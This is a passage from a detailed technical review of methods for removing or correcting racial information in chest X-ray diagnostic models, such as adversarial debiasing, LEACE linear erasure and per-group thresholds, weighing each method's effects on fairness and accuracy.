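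Reweighting doesn't necessarily remove a model's encoding of race, because networks can encode race even when training doesn't reward it. Glocker and colleagues found this in a network trained on photographs. Reweighting also leaves the labels unchanged, so a scan with an effusion that a radiologist missed is still labeled healthy.

### Training an encoder against an adversary

Adversarial debiasing acts on the representation. It comes from a different problem, in which developers have labeled images from one source and want a model that also works on unlabeled images from another. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, trained a network to use features that don't reveal which source an image came from. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, developed this into the DANN method. For fairness,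 developers apply the same method to the patient's race instead of the image's source.

The model has three parts. The encoder, which is the backbone of an ordinary disease model, turns the X-ray into a representation. The disease head predicts the disease from it, and the adversary tries to predict race from the same numbers. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes representations for a batch of X-rays.
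2. The disease head and the adversary make their predictions. Each receives a loss, the training penalty described earlier.
3. The disease head changes its weights to reduce the disease loss, and the adversary changes its weights to reduce the race loss.
4. The encoder changes its weights to reduce the disease loss and increase the race loss.

The encoder and the disease head therefore minimize

disease loss − λ × race loss,

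while the adversary minimizes the race loss. The number λ is the weight that developers give to hiding race.

Standard training software only minimizes, so Ganin and Lempitsky added a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged. The adversary then passes back a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how each change to the encoder would affect the race loss. The layer multiplies these numbers by −λ, so the encoder's updates make race harder to predict instead of easier. Brown and colleagues used the same method in their shortcut tests.

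If the representation contains no information about race, the adversary can only use the size of each group. About 19% of the scans from White and Black patients in MIMIC-CXR come from Black patients. An adversary that predicts a 19% chance of "Black" for every scan has an average loss of about 0.49, the lowest possible with perfect removal. A loss above 0.49 means that the adversary is making confident but wrong predictions, which could be reversed to make them right, so it doesn't show better removal.

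With λ at zero, the result is an ordinary disease model. How large λ needs to be depends on how much recognizing race reduces the disease loss. In the earlier example of two patients with identical signs of lung disease, recognizing race reduced that loss by only 0.018. For two groups of equal size, revealing race completely would reduce the adversary's loss by about 0.69. At any λ above roughly 0.03, hiding race would therefore give the encoder a lower total loss than revealing it.

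That calculation assumes that the encoder can hide race without losing any signs of disease. If race and disease share features, hiding race increases the disease loss and requires a larger λ. But when λ is very large, the disease loss has almost no effect on training. An encoder that produced the same representation for every patient would give an adversary no information about race, but it would be useless for diagnosis.

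### A fooled adversary does not prove removal

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed early on that the adversary's failure can be misleading. They trained networks to predict whether a Twitter message was positive or negative while hiding the writer's race, which an earlier project had inferred from location and wording. The messages were split evenly between two racial groups, so guessing the writer's race would be right 50% of the time.

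Adversarial training removed some of the information but not all of it. By the end of training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary on the same messages. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on messages the encoder had never processed. When the main task was to predict whether a message mentioned another user, the new classifier reached 63.1%. Without adversarial training, the figures for the two main tasks were 64.5% and 71.5%.

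A likely reason is that the encoder kept changing while the adversary trained. Whenever the adversary learned a cue, the encoder could change that cue, and it only had to prevent the adversary in its current state from detecting race. A classifier trained afterward works with a fixed encoder. Memorization doesn't explain the result, because new classifiers also recovered race from the training messages, with an accuracy of up to 64.3%.

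Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher weights and several adversaries at once, but none of these removed all the demographic information. Using five adversaries reduced the new classifier's accuracy on the first task to 54.8%, and using ten made training fail. At a weight of 5, the network could no longer classify messages as positive or negative.

These were small text networks from 2018, and the amounts that leaked may not carry over to X-rays. The flaw in the check still applies, because it doesn't depend on the type of data. Anyone who claims to have removed race from an image model needs to train a new probe on the finished representation, preferably one more powerful than the adversary.

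### Linear erasure

Adversarial debiasing requires retraining the network, while linear erasure uses a single formula to edit the representation of a network that is already trained. Linear erasure relies on a proof in *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) that no linear classifier can predict race better than a constant guess if and only if every racial group has the same average representation.

The LEACE method makes the averages equal in three steps. It rescales the representation so that it varies equally in every direction, removes the direction along which the groups' averages differ, and then undoes the rescaling. For a representation *x* with overall average *μ*, this gives

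r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where W does the rescaling, W⁺ undoes it and P picks out the direction to remove. Of all the linear edits that make the averages equal, this one changes the representation least. With two racial groups, it removes only one direction out of, say, 1,024.

The toy model from earlier is an ideal case, in which the sum of two numbers determined the disease and their difference determined race. LEACE would replace both numbers with their average. A patient with 1.2 and 0.4 would then have 0.8 and 0.8, which leaves the sum at 1.6 and removes race completely.

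Kim and colleagues used residualization, which subtracts from each number the part that race predicts. This also makes the averages equal. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that residualization needs the protected attribute of every patient whose representation it edits, whereas LEACE needs it only for the patients used to set up the formula. A hospital with incomplete race records could therefore use LEACE but not residualization.

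*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes two other linear methods, which choose the edit differently. RLACE trains a linear edit against a linear adversary. SPLINCE equalizes the averages and preserves the representation's covariance with the task label, which here would be the disease.

A stronger probe may still recover race, because groups with equal averages can have different distributions. Suppose one number in the representation is always 0 for patients in one group, and is −1 or +1 equally often in the other. Both groups average 0, so a fitted linear probe gives the number no weight and can't tell the groups apart. A probe that can square the number can identify every patient's group, because the square is 0 in one group and 1 in the other.

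Real representations contain patterns of this kind. After linear removal, a small neural network that Kim and colleagues tried recognized race better than linear probes had on average before removal. For sex, the network reached an AUROC of 0.97. Residualization could add to such patterns. If a number is exactly 0 for many patients of both races, subtracting a different amount for each race leaves the patients of one race with a different value from those of the other.

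How much this leakage matters depends on the disease classifier. After linear erasure, every linear disease score has the same average in both groups, though its error rates can still differ. A nonlinear classifier could use any racial information that remains. The guarantee applies only to the data used to set up the erasure formula. He and colleagues note that a fully trained linear probe must score 0.5 on those data, so that score doesn't show what would happen with new patients.

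### The price of making predictions independent of race

Removing every trace of race from a model would limit its accuracy wherever disease prevalence differs between racial groups. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a model's predictions are independent of group membership, its error rates in two groups must add up to at least the difference in prevalence between them.

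If the share of a group that a model flags differs from the share that is sick, its error rate for that group is at least the difference. Independence requires the model to flag the same share, *q*, of both groups. In MIMIC-CXR, the share with effusions is 27% for White patients and 16% for Black patients, so the model's error rates for the two groups are at least the distances from *q* to 27% and from *q* to 16%. These distances add up to at least 11 percentage points for any *q*, so at least one group has an error rate of 5.5% or more.

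The next table shows the best any such model could do. The last column takes into account that about 81% of these scans come from White patients.

| Share flagged in both groups | Errors per 100 scans, White | Errors per 100 scans, Black | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 11 missed effusions | 0 | 8.9% |
| 20% | 7 missed effusions | 4 false alarms | 6.4% |
| 27% | 0 | 11 false alarms | 2.1% |

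A developer who wanted only the lowest overall error rate would choose the last row, where all the errors fall on the smaller group. Zhao and Gordon point out that the overall error can be small even when the smaller group's error is large.

If independence is only approximate, the floor falls by the remaining difference in the share of patients flagged. For example, if that share is 5 percentage points higher among White patients than among Black patients, the floor is 6 points instead of 11.

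The theorem rules out a model that is both independent of race and nearly perfect, but it doesn't imply that removing race would make every model worse. The effusion model that Glocker and colleagues trained has an error rate of about 20% for White patients and 16% for Black patients, calculated from its sensitivities and false positive rates. These rates add up to 36 points, far above the theorem's minimum, so the theorem doesn't show that removing race would make this model worse.

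The error after debiasing can also be much higher than the theoretical minimum. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on US census data to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31% of the men and 11% of the women. Without debiasing, the error rates for men and women added up to 27.5 percentage points. Training with a heavily weighted adversary cut the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners from 18.9 to 2.8 points, but it raised the sum of the error rates to 36.0 points, more than twice the minimum of about 17.

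A more serious limitation for medical use is that the theorem counts a missed effusion and a false alarm as equally bad. The effusion model flags about 39% of White patients and 25% of Black patients. Suppose its scores follow bell curves and someone raises the threshold for White patients until the model flags 25% of them too. Fewer false alarms would reduce the sum of the error rates from 36 points to 32, but the model would miss 32% of White patients' effusions, twice as many as before. Lowering the threshold for Black patients until the model flags 39% of them would raise their sensitivity from 79% to 90% and their false positive rate from 15% to 29%. The theorem doesn't determine which change is better.

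### Hiding race only among patients with the same diagnosis

When effusions are more common in one racial group, the presence of an effusion carries a little information about race. DANN therefore penalizes the encoder for representing effusions. CDANN, the conditional version, avoids this penalty by hiding race separately among patients with an effusion and among patients without one.

One way to remove race from a model is to train a separate adversary for each disease label. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) uses this design. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes a version with an additional adversary that compares all patients after correcting for differences in how common each label is. For a single disease, this version has one disease classifier and three adversaries.

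| | DANN | CDANN |
|---|---|---|
| Race must be unpredictable among | all patients together | the sick and the healthy separately |
| Fairness criterion, if removal is perfect | demographic parity | equalized odds |
| Can a perfect disease model satisfy it? | only if prevalence is equal | yes |
| Labels needed for training | disease and race | disease and race, with disease labels that are equally reliable in every group |

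Zhao and colleagues proved that if the representations match across groups within each label, any classifier built on them satisfies equalized odds. The model can then flag more patients in the group with more disease, by up to the full difference in prevalence. A perfect effusion detector would flag 27% of White patients and 16% of Black patients, so the 11-point floor on error no longer applies, but equalized odds still conflicts with calibration.

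Developers can't combine the two forms of removal. He and colleagues proved this for linear erasure, and the reason is easy to see with the effusion figures. Take any linear score computed from the representation, and let its average be *s* among sick patients and *h* among healthy ones. Hiding race within each label makes *s* and *h* the same in both groups. Hiding it among all patients as well requires the groups' overall averages to be equal:

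0.27*s* + 0.73*h* = 0.16*s* + 0.84*h*.

This simplifies to 0.11(*s* − *h*) = 0, so sick and healthy patients must have the same average score. A method that hides race among all patients can therefore keep a linear signal of the disease only if race remains detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

He and colleagues found this pattern on chest X-rays, although the attribute they removed was the presence of a chest tube, not race. The disease was pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung that doctors often treat with such a tube. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker who used the representation predicted the tube less well than someone who knew only the diagnosis. An auditor might take that weaker prediction as proof that the removal had worked. Their version of LEACE, which equalizes the averages within each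 diagnosis, recovered most of the accuracy that linear disease classifiers had lost with ordinary LEACE.

CDANN avoids the floor by relying on the labels, which may be wrong. In the earlier example of biased records, radiologists missed 100 sick patients in group B and none in group A, so 100 of the 800 patients recorded as healthy in group B were sick. CDANN requires the "healthy" patients in both groups to look alike in the representation. A model that detected every sick patient would violate this requirement, because 12.5% of group B's "healthy" patients would show signs of disease and none of group A's would. The encoder can meet the requirement by removing those signs from the representation, and the model would then learn to repeat the radiologists' mistakes.

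Matching within labels also assumes that a label means the same thing in both groups. If sick patients in one group come to the hospital at a later stage of disease, CDANN has to remove the difference in severity from the features, as Petersen and colleagues warned.

### When removal can improve a diagnosis

Researchers first developed these methods to equalize the share of positive predictions across groups, and others later adopted them in the hope of making diagnoses more accurate. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) examines whether that hope is justified.

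They call removal effective if it takes out race information that an ordinary model would have encoded, and harmless if the remaining representation predicts the label as well as the whole image could. They prove that removal can't be both when the training and test data have the same distribution. In their theory, a well-trained ordinary model encodes race only if race-related features help to predict the label in the training data, so removal can be effective only in that case. But removal is harmless only if, in the test data, those features add nothing to a prediction made from the signs of disease.

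The half of the proof about effectiveness rests on a doubtful assumption, since networks with no incentive to encode race also encode it. If an ordinary disease model carries race information that doesn't help with its task, removing that information might not make the model less effective. Jones and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail, for example when a model has too little training data, and that removal might then help the model learn more efficiently.

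The argument that removal can reduce accuracy doesn't need the assumption. Discarding information can't make the recorded label easier to predict, so if a model has enough training data, removal can only lower its accuracy or leave it unchanged on patients like those it was trained on. Random splits of a single dataset are therefore a poor place to look for benefits. But if the recorded labels are biased, a model that departs from them may be more accurate about the patients and still score worse on the test.

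Removal can therefore improve measured accuracy mainly when the training data contain a bias that the test data lack. Jones and colleagues tested this on five datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and eye images, using eleven combinations of dataset and patient attribute. They added one kind of bias at a time to one group's training data, then used test data without the added bias to compare a popular adversarial method with ordinary training.

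| Bias added to one group's training data | Effect of removal on accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | None or negative, in both groups |
| Half of the sick patients' images made less sharp (presentation) | Positive for the affected group, if the groups were easy to tell apart |
| Half of the sick patients left out (prevalence) | Little benefit |
| Half of the sick patients labeled healthy (annotation) | Little benefit |

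When the groups were hard to tell apart, removal reduced accuracy in both, regardless of the bias. The team suggests that in those cases the features that reveal the group are more entangled with the signs of disease. A conditional method that hides the group within each label showed the same trends.

Race is easy to recognize in chest X-rays, so one of the conditions for removal to help is met. But removal did little to correct the biases that most concern critics of these models, which are missed diagnoses and distorted prevalence. The example of the two patients with identical signs shows why it can't correct missed diagnoses. If doctors missed half of the second group's cases, a model that can't recognize race would estimate both patients' risk at 35%, when it is actually 43%. The model spreads the error over both groups instead of correcting it, and at a threshold of 40% it would miss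 both patients.

The experiments may understate what complete removal could achieve. Jones and colleagues chose their settings by checking that the adversary did no better than guessing from the groups' sizes alone, a kind of check that Elazar and Goldberg found unreliable. Reducing sharpness is also a crude way to imitate how a disease can look different between groups. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that artificial biases are unlikely to capture the complexity of real ones. A realistic test would need biased data for training and unbiased data for testing, but a hospital that had unbiased data could train on them instead.

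## What removal did when it was tested

Gichoya and colleagues thought technical attempts to make medical imaging models "colorblind" were "unlikely to succeed". They had found race information in most parts of the image and at every level of detail, so it might be impossible to isolate. Researchers have since tested removal, mostly on chest X-rays. Removal succeeds if it makes race hard to predict from the model and also makes the model's errors fairer without reducing accuracy for patients, but few experiments measured both effects.

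### Closing the gap at the training hospital

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with nine alternatives on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. One was balancing, which shows the model each group equally often. Another trained a separate model for each group. Three focused on the patients for whom the model did worst, and four penalized the model for treating patients with the same diagnosis differently by group. One of these four used an adversary to keep the disease score from revealing the patient's group. The representation behind the score could still encode race, and the team didn't measure whether it did.

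No method did better than simple balancing for the worst-off group. The penalties closed the gaps between ethnic groups, but only at large weights. At those weights, models for "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR had nearly equal sensitivity and false positive rates across the groups, but their AUROC fell sharply and their scores became less well calibrated. No weight improved the AUROC for any group, and false positives rose whenever sensitivity did. When the team chose models by the AUROC of the worst-off group, the chosen models had weak penalties that left the gaps open.

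Two years later, Yang and colleagues reported a more favorable result on MIMIC-CXR with several methods, including the adversarial method DANN. In their main example, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and patients under 40. Some models trained with DANN or GroupDRO closed that gap at a similar AUROC. The team saw the same pattern for other combinations of finding and patient attribute.

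The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhang's team tried to equalize both kinds of error across groups, while Yang's judged fairness mainly by the gap between groups in missed disease. That gap can close when one group's scores shift relative to the threshold, a shift that hardly affects AUROC. Yang's team also looked for the best compromises among 216 models for each combination of finding and attribute, and with so many models, some will have a small gap partly by chance.

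Calibration worsened in both studies. Among Yang and colleagues' "no finding" models, the trade-off between error-rate gaps and calibration gaps described earlier for race also held for age and sex. The fairer models also had lower average precision and F1 scores.

### When a gap closes because everyone does worse

Philosophers use the term "leveling down" for equality achieved by making the better-off worse off. It is easy to do this to a diagnostic model. The "no finding" network that Glocker and colleagues trained on MIMIC-CXR misses 19% of sick White patients and 25% of sick Black patients. If a hospital replaced a random half of the network's decisions with coin flips, those rates would rise to 34.5% and 37.5%. The gap would fall from 6 percentage points to 3, and the gap in false alarms would also halve, but both groups would be much worse off.

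In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested a range of fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The tasks were to recognize features such as eyeglasses, and the protected attribute was sex. The existing methods lowered accuracy for both men and women, and more for the group that had started out ahead. These results don't concern race or medicine, but they match what Zhang's team found on chest X-rays.

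Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to the size of modern networks. A large network can learn to label nearly all its training images correctly in both groups, so a penalty for unequal errors has little to correct. The gap appears only on new images, which play no part in the penalty. But anything that disturbs training can make the network worse for everyone, which also tends to shrink the gap.

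*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces the problem to the definitions of fairness. Equal opportunity requires the same detection rate in both groups but doesn't specify how high it should be, so a developer who enforces equality and otherwise maximizes accuracy will often get a model that does worse for the better-off group. One exception is a model that can't treat the groups differently, but chest X-ray networks probably can, because they recognize race so easily.

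The gap between groups can also widen while results for the worse-off group improve. Zietlow and colleagues trained a model on additional artificial photographs. Accuracy for the worse-off group rose from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in true positive rates between men and women grew from 23 to 25 points. They recommend judging a model by its accuracy for the worst-off group and collecting more data on that group. For a diagnostic model, that would mean reporting each group's missed disease and false alarms alongside the gap between groups.

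### Tests at other hospitals

A model that is fair where its developers trained it may not be fair elsewhere. Yang and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from Boston, and tested them on images from five other collections. Models that ranked patients well in Boston usually did so elsewhere, but fairness carried over unreliably. For effusions, the fairness gap between age groups in Boston almost perfectly predicted the gap elsewhere (a correlation of 0.98). For pneumothorax, comparing White men with Black women, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative for five of the 16 combinations of finding and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 for three more.

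A model's gap in error rates between groups at a new hospital equals its gap at the old one plus any difference in how much each group's error rate changes. In one example, a "no finding" model trained at Stanford had almost no gap between men and women there. In Boston, the share of sick patients it classified as healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. This created a 3.2-point gap, which removing the gap at Stanford could not have prevented.

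The team then compared eight rules for choosing a model when a developer has only the training hospital's data. It considered only models whose AUROC was close to that of the best ordinary model. Choosing the model whose representations encoded the least about the attribute led to smaller gaps outside Boston, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. In a separate comparison of training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap outside Boston.

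This is the most encouraging evidence for removal, but little of it concerns race. The averages cover 42 settings, each a combination of an external collection, a finding and an attribute. Only CheXpert records race, and the collections' recorded labels and attributes give the following count:

| External collection | Findings | Attributes | Settings | Settings involving race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
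| CheXpert (California) | 4 | age, sex, race, sex with race | 16 | 8 |
| NIH (Maryland) | 4 | age, sex | 8 | 0 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 4 | age, sex | 8 | 0 |
| VinDr (Vietnam) | 4 | age, sex | 8 | 0 |
| SIIM (Maryland) | 1 | age, sex | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | | 42 | 8 |

Only four of the 42 settings concern race alone, and four more combine it with sex. The average could therefore improve even if removal made racial gaps worse. For example, if DANN widened the gap by 3 points in each of the eight settings involving race and narrowed it by 2 points in each of the 34 other settings, the average would still improve by about 1 point.

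Stanford is also an easy test for a model that learned a racial shortcut in Boston, because recorded disease rates differ between Black and White patients in the same direction at both hospitals. A stricter test would use a hospital where the difference is reversed or absent.

The reported *P* values make the results look far more certain than they are. Yang and colleagues give *P* = 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴ for choosing the least encoding versus choosing the smallest gap, and *P* = 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN versus ordinary training. They used a rank-sum test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to be lower than those in another. With 42 values in each set, this test cannot give a *P* value below about 6 × 10⁻²⁵, even if every value in one set is lower than every value in the other.

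The test must therefore have compared more than 42 values per method, almost certainly the 1,000 averages the team calculated for each method by randomly redrawing its data. Redrawing measures how uncertain an average is but doesn't add evidence. With 10,000 redraws from the same patients, the *P* values would have been far smaller still.

If the test compared 1,000 averages with 1,000 others, its *P* values imply that the least-encoding rule had the smaller gap in about 76% of all possible pairs, and that DANN beat ordinary training in about 80%. A second version of the least-encoding rule, which measured encoding by AUROC instead of accuracy, had the smaller gap in only 59%. These figures favor removal, but chance could easily produce differences this large. Comparing the methods within each of the 42 settings they shared might give a firmer answer.

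### Distorting, masking and cropping the images

Developers can change the images instead of changing how the model learns. In *Drop the shortcuts* (2024), Wang, Kuo and colleagues distorted 194,359 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR much more than ordinary augmentation does. They rotated images by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and bent them with a fisheye effect.

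Race became harder to recognize. The AUROC of models trained to predict race fell from 0.95 to 0.83 for Black patients, from 0.95 to 0.82 for White patients and from 0.94 to 0.71 for Asian patients. The team then trained disease models for ten findings on the distorted images and compared error rates between groups:

| Attribute | Gap in error rate, ordinary training | Gap in error rate, distorted images | Relative change |
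|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5.5 points | 5.2 points | −5% |
| Age | 20.8 points | 17.9 points | −14% |
| Sex | 2.7 points | 2.1 points | −22% |

For race, the gap narrowed by 0.3 points, and the 95% intervals for the two gaps overlap almost completely (1.0 to 10.0 and 0.7 to 9.7). The racial gap in calibration error widened slightly, from 0.015 to 0.018, and the average AUROC for the findings fell from 0.744 to 0.724. Distorting the images only at test time, without retraining the model, narrowed the racial gap in error rate to 4.7 points but widened the racial gap in precision from 4.4 to 6.0.

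The distortion hardly affected sex recognition (AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.986), yet the gap between men and women shrank the most in relative terms. Race recognition fell much further, but the racial gap barely changed. These results don't fit the explanation that hiding demographic information made the models fairer. If the distortion helped, it may have done so in another way, such as by making the models less sensitive to how technicians position patients.

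Wang and colleagues reported larger improvements for a model that detects Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. The gap in error rate between age groups fell by 53%, and the gap between men and women fell by 31%. This part of the study included only 272 people, 91% of them White, so the team didn't compare racial groups.

Dishantkumar Sutariya and Eike Petersen tested three gentler changes in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, published in March 2026. Masking blacks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Cropping trims the image to a rectangle containing the lungs. The third method adjusts contrast separately in small areas of the image. They trained disease models on one frontal X-ray per patient from MIMIC-CXR and repeated each experiment five times. The racial gap in the last two columns is the average difference between racial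 groups in the AUROC for findings.

| Method | Race probe, MIMIC-CXR | Race probe, CheXpert | Findings, MIMIC-CXR | Findings, CheXpert | Racial gap, MIMIC-CXR | Racial gap, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 | 0.033 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.032 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.035 | 0.068 |
| Contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.028 | 0.071 |

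Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can reduce racial shortcut learning while maintaining diagnostic performance. Their results support the claim about performance well, since cropping lowered AUROC by at most 0.004, but they don't support the claim about shortcut learning well. Cropping lowered the race probe's score only on CheXpert, a Stanford collection that the team used only for testing. The score didn't fall on images from Boston, where the probe was trained. The drop on CheXpert may mean that the probe transferred less well to Stanford's images, not that the representation contained less information about race.

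A lower probe score also wouldn't show that a model had stopped using race. With cropping, the racial gap in AUROC narrowed on CheXpert but widened slightly on MIMIC-CXR. With contrast adjustment, the gap narrowed on both, although race remained just as easy to recognize. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and AUROC can stay the same even when one group's scores shift enough to change who falls below the threshold.

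Masking lowered the race probe's score more than cropping did. But on CheXpert, it also reduced the overall AUROC for findings by 0.046 and left the racial gap unchanged.

### Foundation models and pathology slides

Developers who use a foundation model usually can't retrain it, but they can edit the representations it produces. Askari and Golnari used LEACE to remove race, sex and age together from representations of CheXpert images. For BiomedCLIP, a linear probe's AUROC for race fell from 0.70 to 0.51, nearly the level of guessing. For RAD-DINO, it fell from 0.80 to 0.54. A small neural network could still recognize race from the edited representations, with an AUROC of 0.59 for BiomedCLIP and 0.67 for RAD-DINO.

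Removal lowered AUROC by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO, and its benefit for racial fairness is uncertain. The difference in underdiagnosis between Black and White patients roughly halved with BiomedCLIP, though chance could explain this, and it barely changed with RAD-DINO. The clear improvements were in age gaps. The models underdiagnosed patients under 40 most, and the gap between them and the largest age group shrank by 11.3 points with BiomedCLIP (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 15.3) and by 3.5 points with RAD-DINO.

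Not every age group benefited. The BiomedCLIP models' underdiagnosis rate for patients aged 80 or over was 2.7 points lower than the rate for the largest age group before the edit and 3.5 points higher afterward. The team also included the test patients when it calculated the edit, so the method might work less well on new patients.

An ordinary probe can also overstate how well an edit has worked. He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of facial attributes, treating one attribute as the task and removing the other. The more closely the two were associated, the more an ordinary probe's result differed from that of a probe run among people with the same task label. Race and disease are only loosely associated in most chest X-ray data, so the difference is probably smaller for race than for the chest tubes the team also studied.

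Pathology models, which analyze microscope slides of tissue, raise a related problem because hospitals stain their slides differently. Wang and colleagues cite a breast cancer model that inferred patients' ethnicity from the staining at one site, which had more Black patients than the others. Removing traces of the hospital could therefore remove one way that race influences a diagnosis. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training removed such traces from pathology foundation models while preserving the accuracy of disease classification. The training targeted differences between hospitals, so the result doesn't show that racial gaps shrank.

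FAIR-Path uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to images with the same label. According to the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, it reduced disparities in performance between demographic groups by up to 88.5%. That is the most favorable figure, and a relative reduction doesn't show whether the gap narrowed because accuracy rose for the worse-off groups or fell for the better-off ones. Judging the method would require the accuracy for each racial group before and after.

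### How the prediction has held up

Gichoya and colleagues were too pessimistic about hiding race. They reasoned that developers couldn't remove a signal without locating it in the image, but linear erasure requires only the difference between the groups' average representations. It lowered the accuracy of linear probes to near chance, which none of the changes to the images did.

The neural networks that Askari and Golnari used as probes still recovered some information about race after removal, and part of what remains may be unavoidable. In CheXpert, the disease labels alone predict race with an AUROC of up to 0.57, so a model that detects those findings well can't make race entirely unpredictable.

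The prediction has been more accurate for fairness. None of these experiments reliably reduced the racial gap in missed disease at an outside hospital without making the model worse in some other way. The strongest improvements were for age, and changes in how well models encoded race poorly predicted changes in the racial gap. These results would be expected if much of the gap comes from differences in age, imaging or labels, but most of the experiments were too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit from removing race.

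Instead of removal, Gichoya and colleagues recommended checking models for racial bias and designing them to equalize outcomes. The second recommendation has the same problem, because the penalties Zhang's team designed to equalize error rates directly succeeded only by making the models worse for every group. The knee pain study, which Gichoya's team cited as their example, instead gave the network a better label to learn from.

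## Remedies that leave the information in the model

Removing racial information from models has not reliably narrowed racial gaps in missed disease, so some developers leave it in and correct the model's decisions instead. The simplest correction is a separate decision threshold for each racial group. This suits models that rank patients about equally well within every group but give one group lower scores, a common pattern in chest X-ray models.

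### A separate threshold for each group

Suppose a model's scores for healthy patients and for patients with an effusion each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, the average scores are 0 for healthy patients and 1.7 for patients with an effusion. In group B, both averages are 0.25 lower. The AUROC is 0.89 in each group. An effusion is present in 27% of group A and 16% of group B, the same rates as for White and Black patients in MIMIC-CXR. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients from each group.

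| | Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Effusions found | False alarms | Positive calls that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.80 | 82% | 21% | 220 of 270 | 155 | 59% |
| Group B, shared threshold | 0.80 | 74% | 15% | 119 of 160 | 123 | 49% |
| Group B, own threshold | 0.55 | 82% | 21% | 131 of 160 | 178 | 42% |

Lowering group B's threshold by 0.25 equalizes both error rates between the groups without retraining. The model then finds 12 more effusions and raises 55 more false alarms. The change also widens the gap between the groups in the share of positive calls that are correct, because equal error rates conflict with calibration.

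Developers choose these thresholds by running the model on patients whose diagnoses they know and finding the score in each group that gives the error rate they want. They can set a threshold to match only one error rate, but both match here because the two groups' curves have the same shape. If group B's sick patients scored only 1.4 above its healthy ones, a threshold that found 82% of its effusions would wrongly flag 31% of its healthy patients. The hospital would then need a better model to equalize both error rates without making group A's results worse.

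One objection to separate thresholds is that two patients with the same score can get different results because of their race. A patient who scores 0.7 is flagged in group B but not in group A. Whether that is unfair depends on why group B scores lower. If the recorded prevalences are right, a patient at the shared threshold has a 25% risk of an effusion in group A and 21% in group B. With separate thresholds, the risks at the thresholds are 25% and 15%, so the hospital would follow up a group B patient with a 15% risk but not a group A patient with a 24% risk.

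But suppose doctors have missed effusions in group B, and its true prevalence is also 27%. If the missed patients score like the other sick ones, the risk at both separate thresholds is 25%, and the shared threshold treats equally ill patients differently. Separate thresholds therefore correct an error if group B's scores understate its risk. If group B really has less disease, separate thresholds detect disease equally well in both groups but treat patients with the same risk differently, and a hospital has to decide which matters more.

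### What separate thresholds require

The hospital needs to know each patient's race when the model reads the image. A group B patient with no recorded race would get the shared threshold, and the chance of finding an effusion would fall from 82% to 74%. The hospital could use the lowest threshold for everyone whose race is missing, but this would cause more false alarms. For patients with parents from both groups, the result could depend on which box someone ticked. Research offers little guidance because most studies, including the one by Lotfinia and colleagues, leave patients whose race is missing or recorded as "other" out of their racial comparisons.

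Each group also needs enough sick patients to set its threshold. If developers choose a threshold to find 80% of cases but have only 30 cases, its true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from about 66% to 94%. Pooling data from several hospitals is a poor solution because the shift can differ between them, as it seems to between Boston and Stanford.

Biased labels can lead a developer to move a threshold in the wrong direction. In the earlier example of biased records, 100 of the 800 patients recorded as healthy in group B were sick. A model that flags 20% of the truly healthy patients and 80% of the sick ones will flag 220 of the 800, so its false positive rate appears to be 27.5%. A developer who wants a 20% false positive rate in every group would raise group B's threshold, and the model would miss even more of the sick patients in that group.

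Separate thresholds for bedside and standing X-rays avoid the first requirement, because the type of image is known for every patient. They narrowed the racial gap in Lotter's study but didn't close it.

### Giving the model race as an input

In *FairREAD*, Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024) combined a race-aware model with separate thresholds. They reasoned that race, sex and age can be medically relevant, but a network may also pick up misleading traces of them in the image. Their method first trains an encoder to hide the three attributes, partly with an adversary. It then feeds the patient's recorded race, sex and age back into the model to rescale the numbers in the encoder's representation. Finally, it sets a threshold for each combination of the three attributes so that the model is right equally often about sick and healthy patients in that group.

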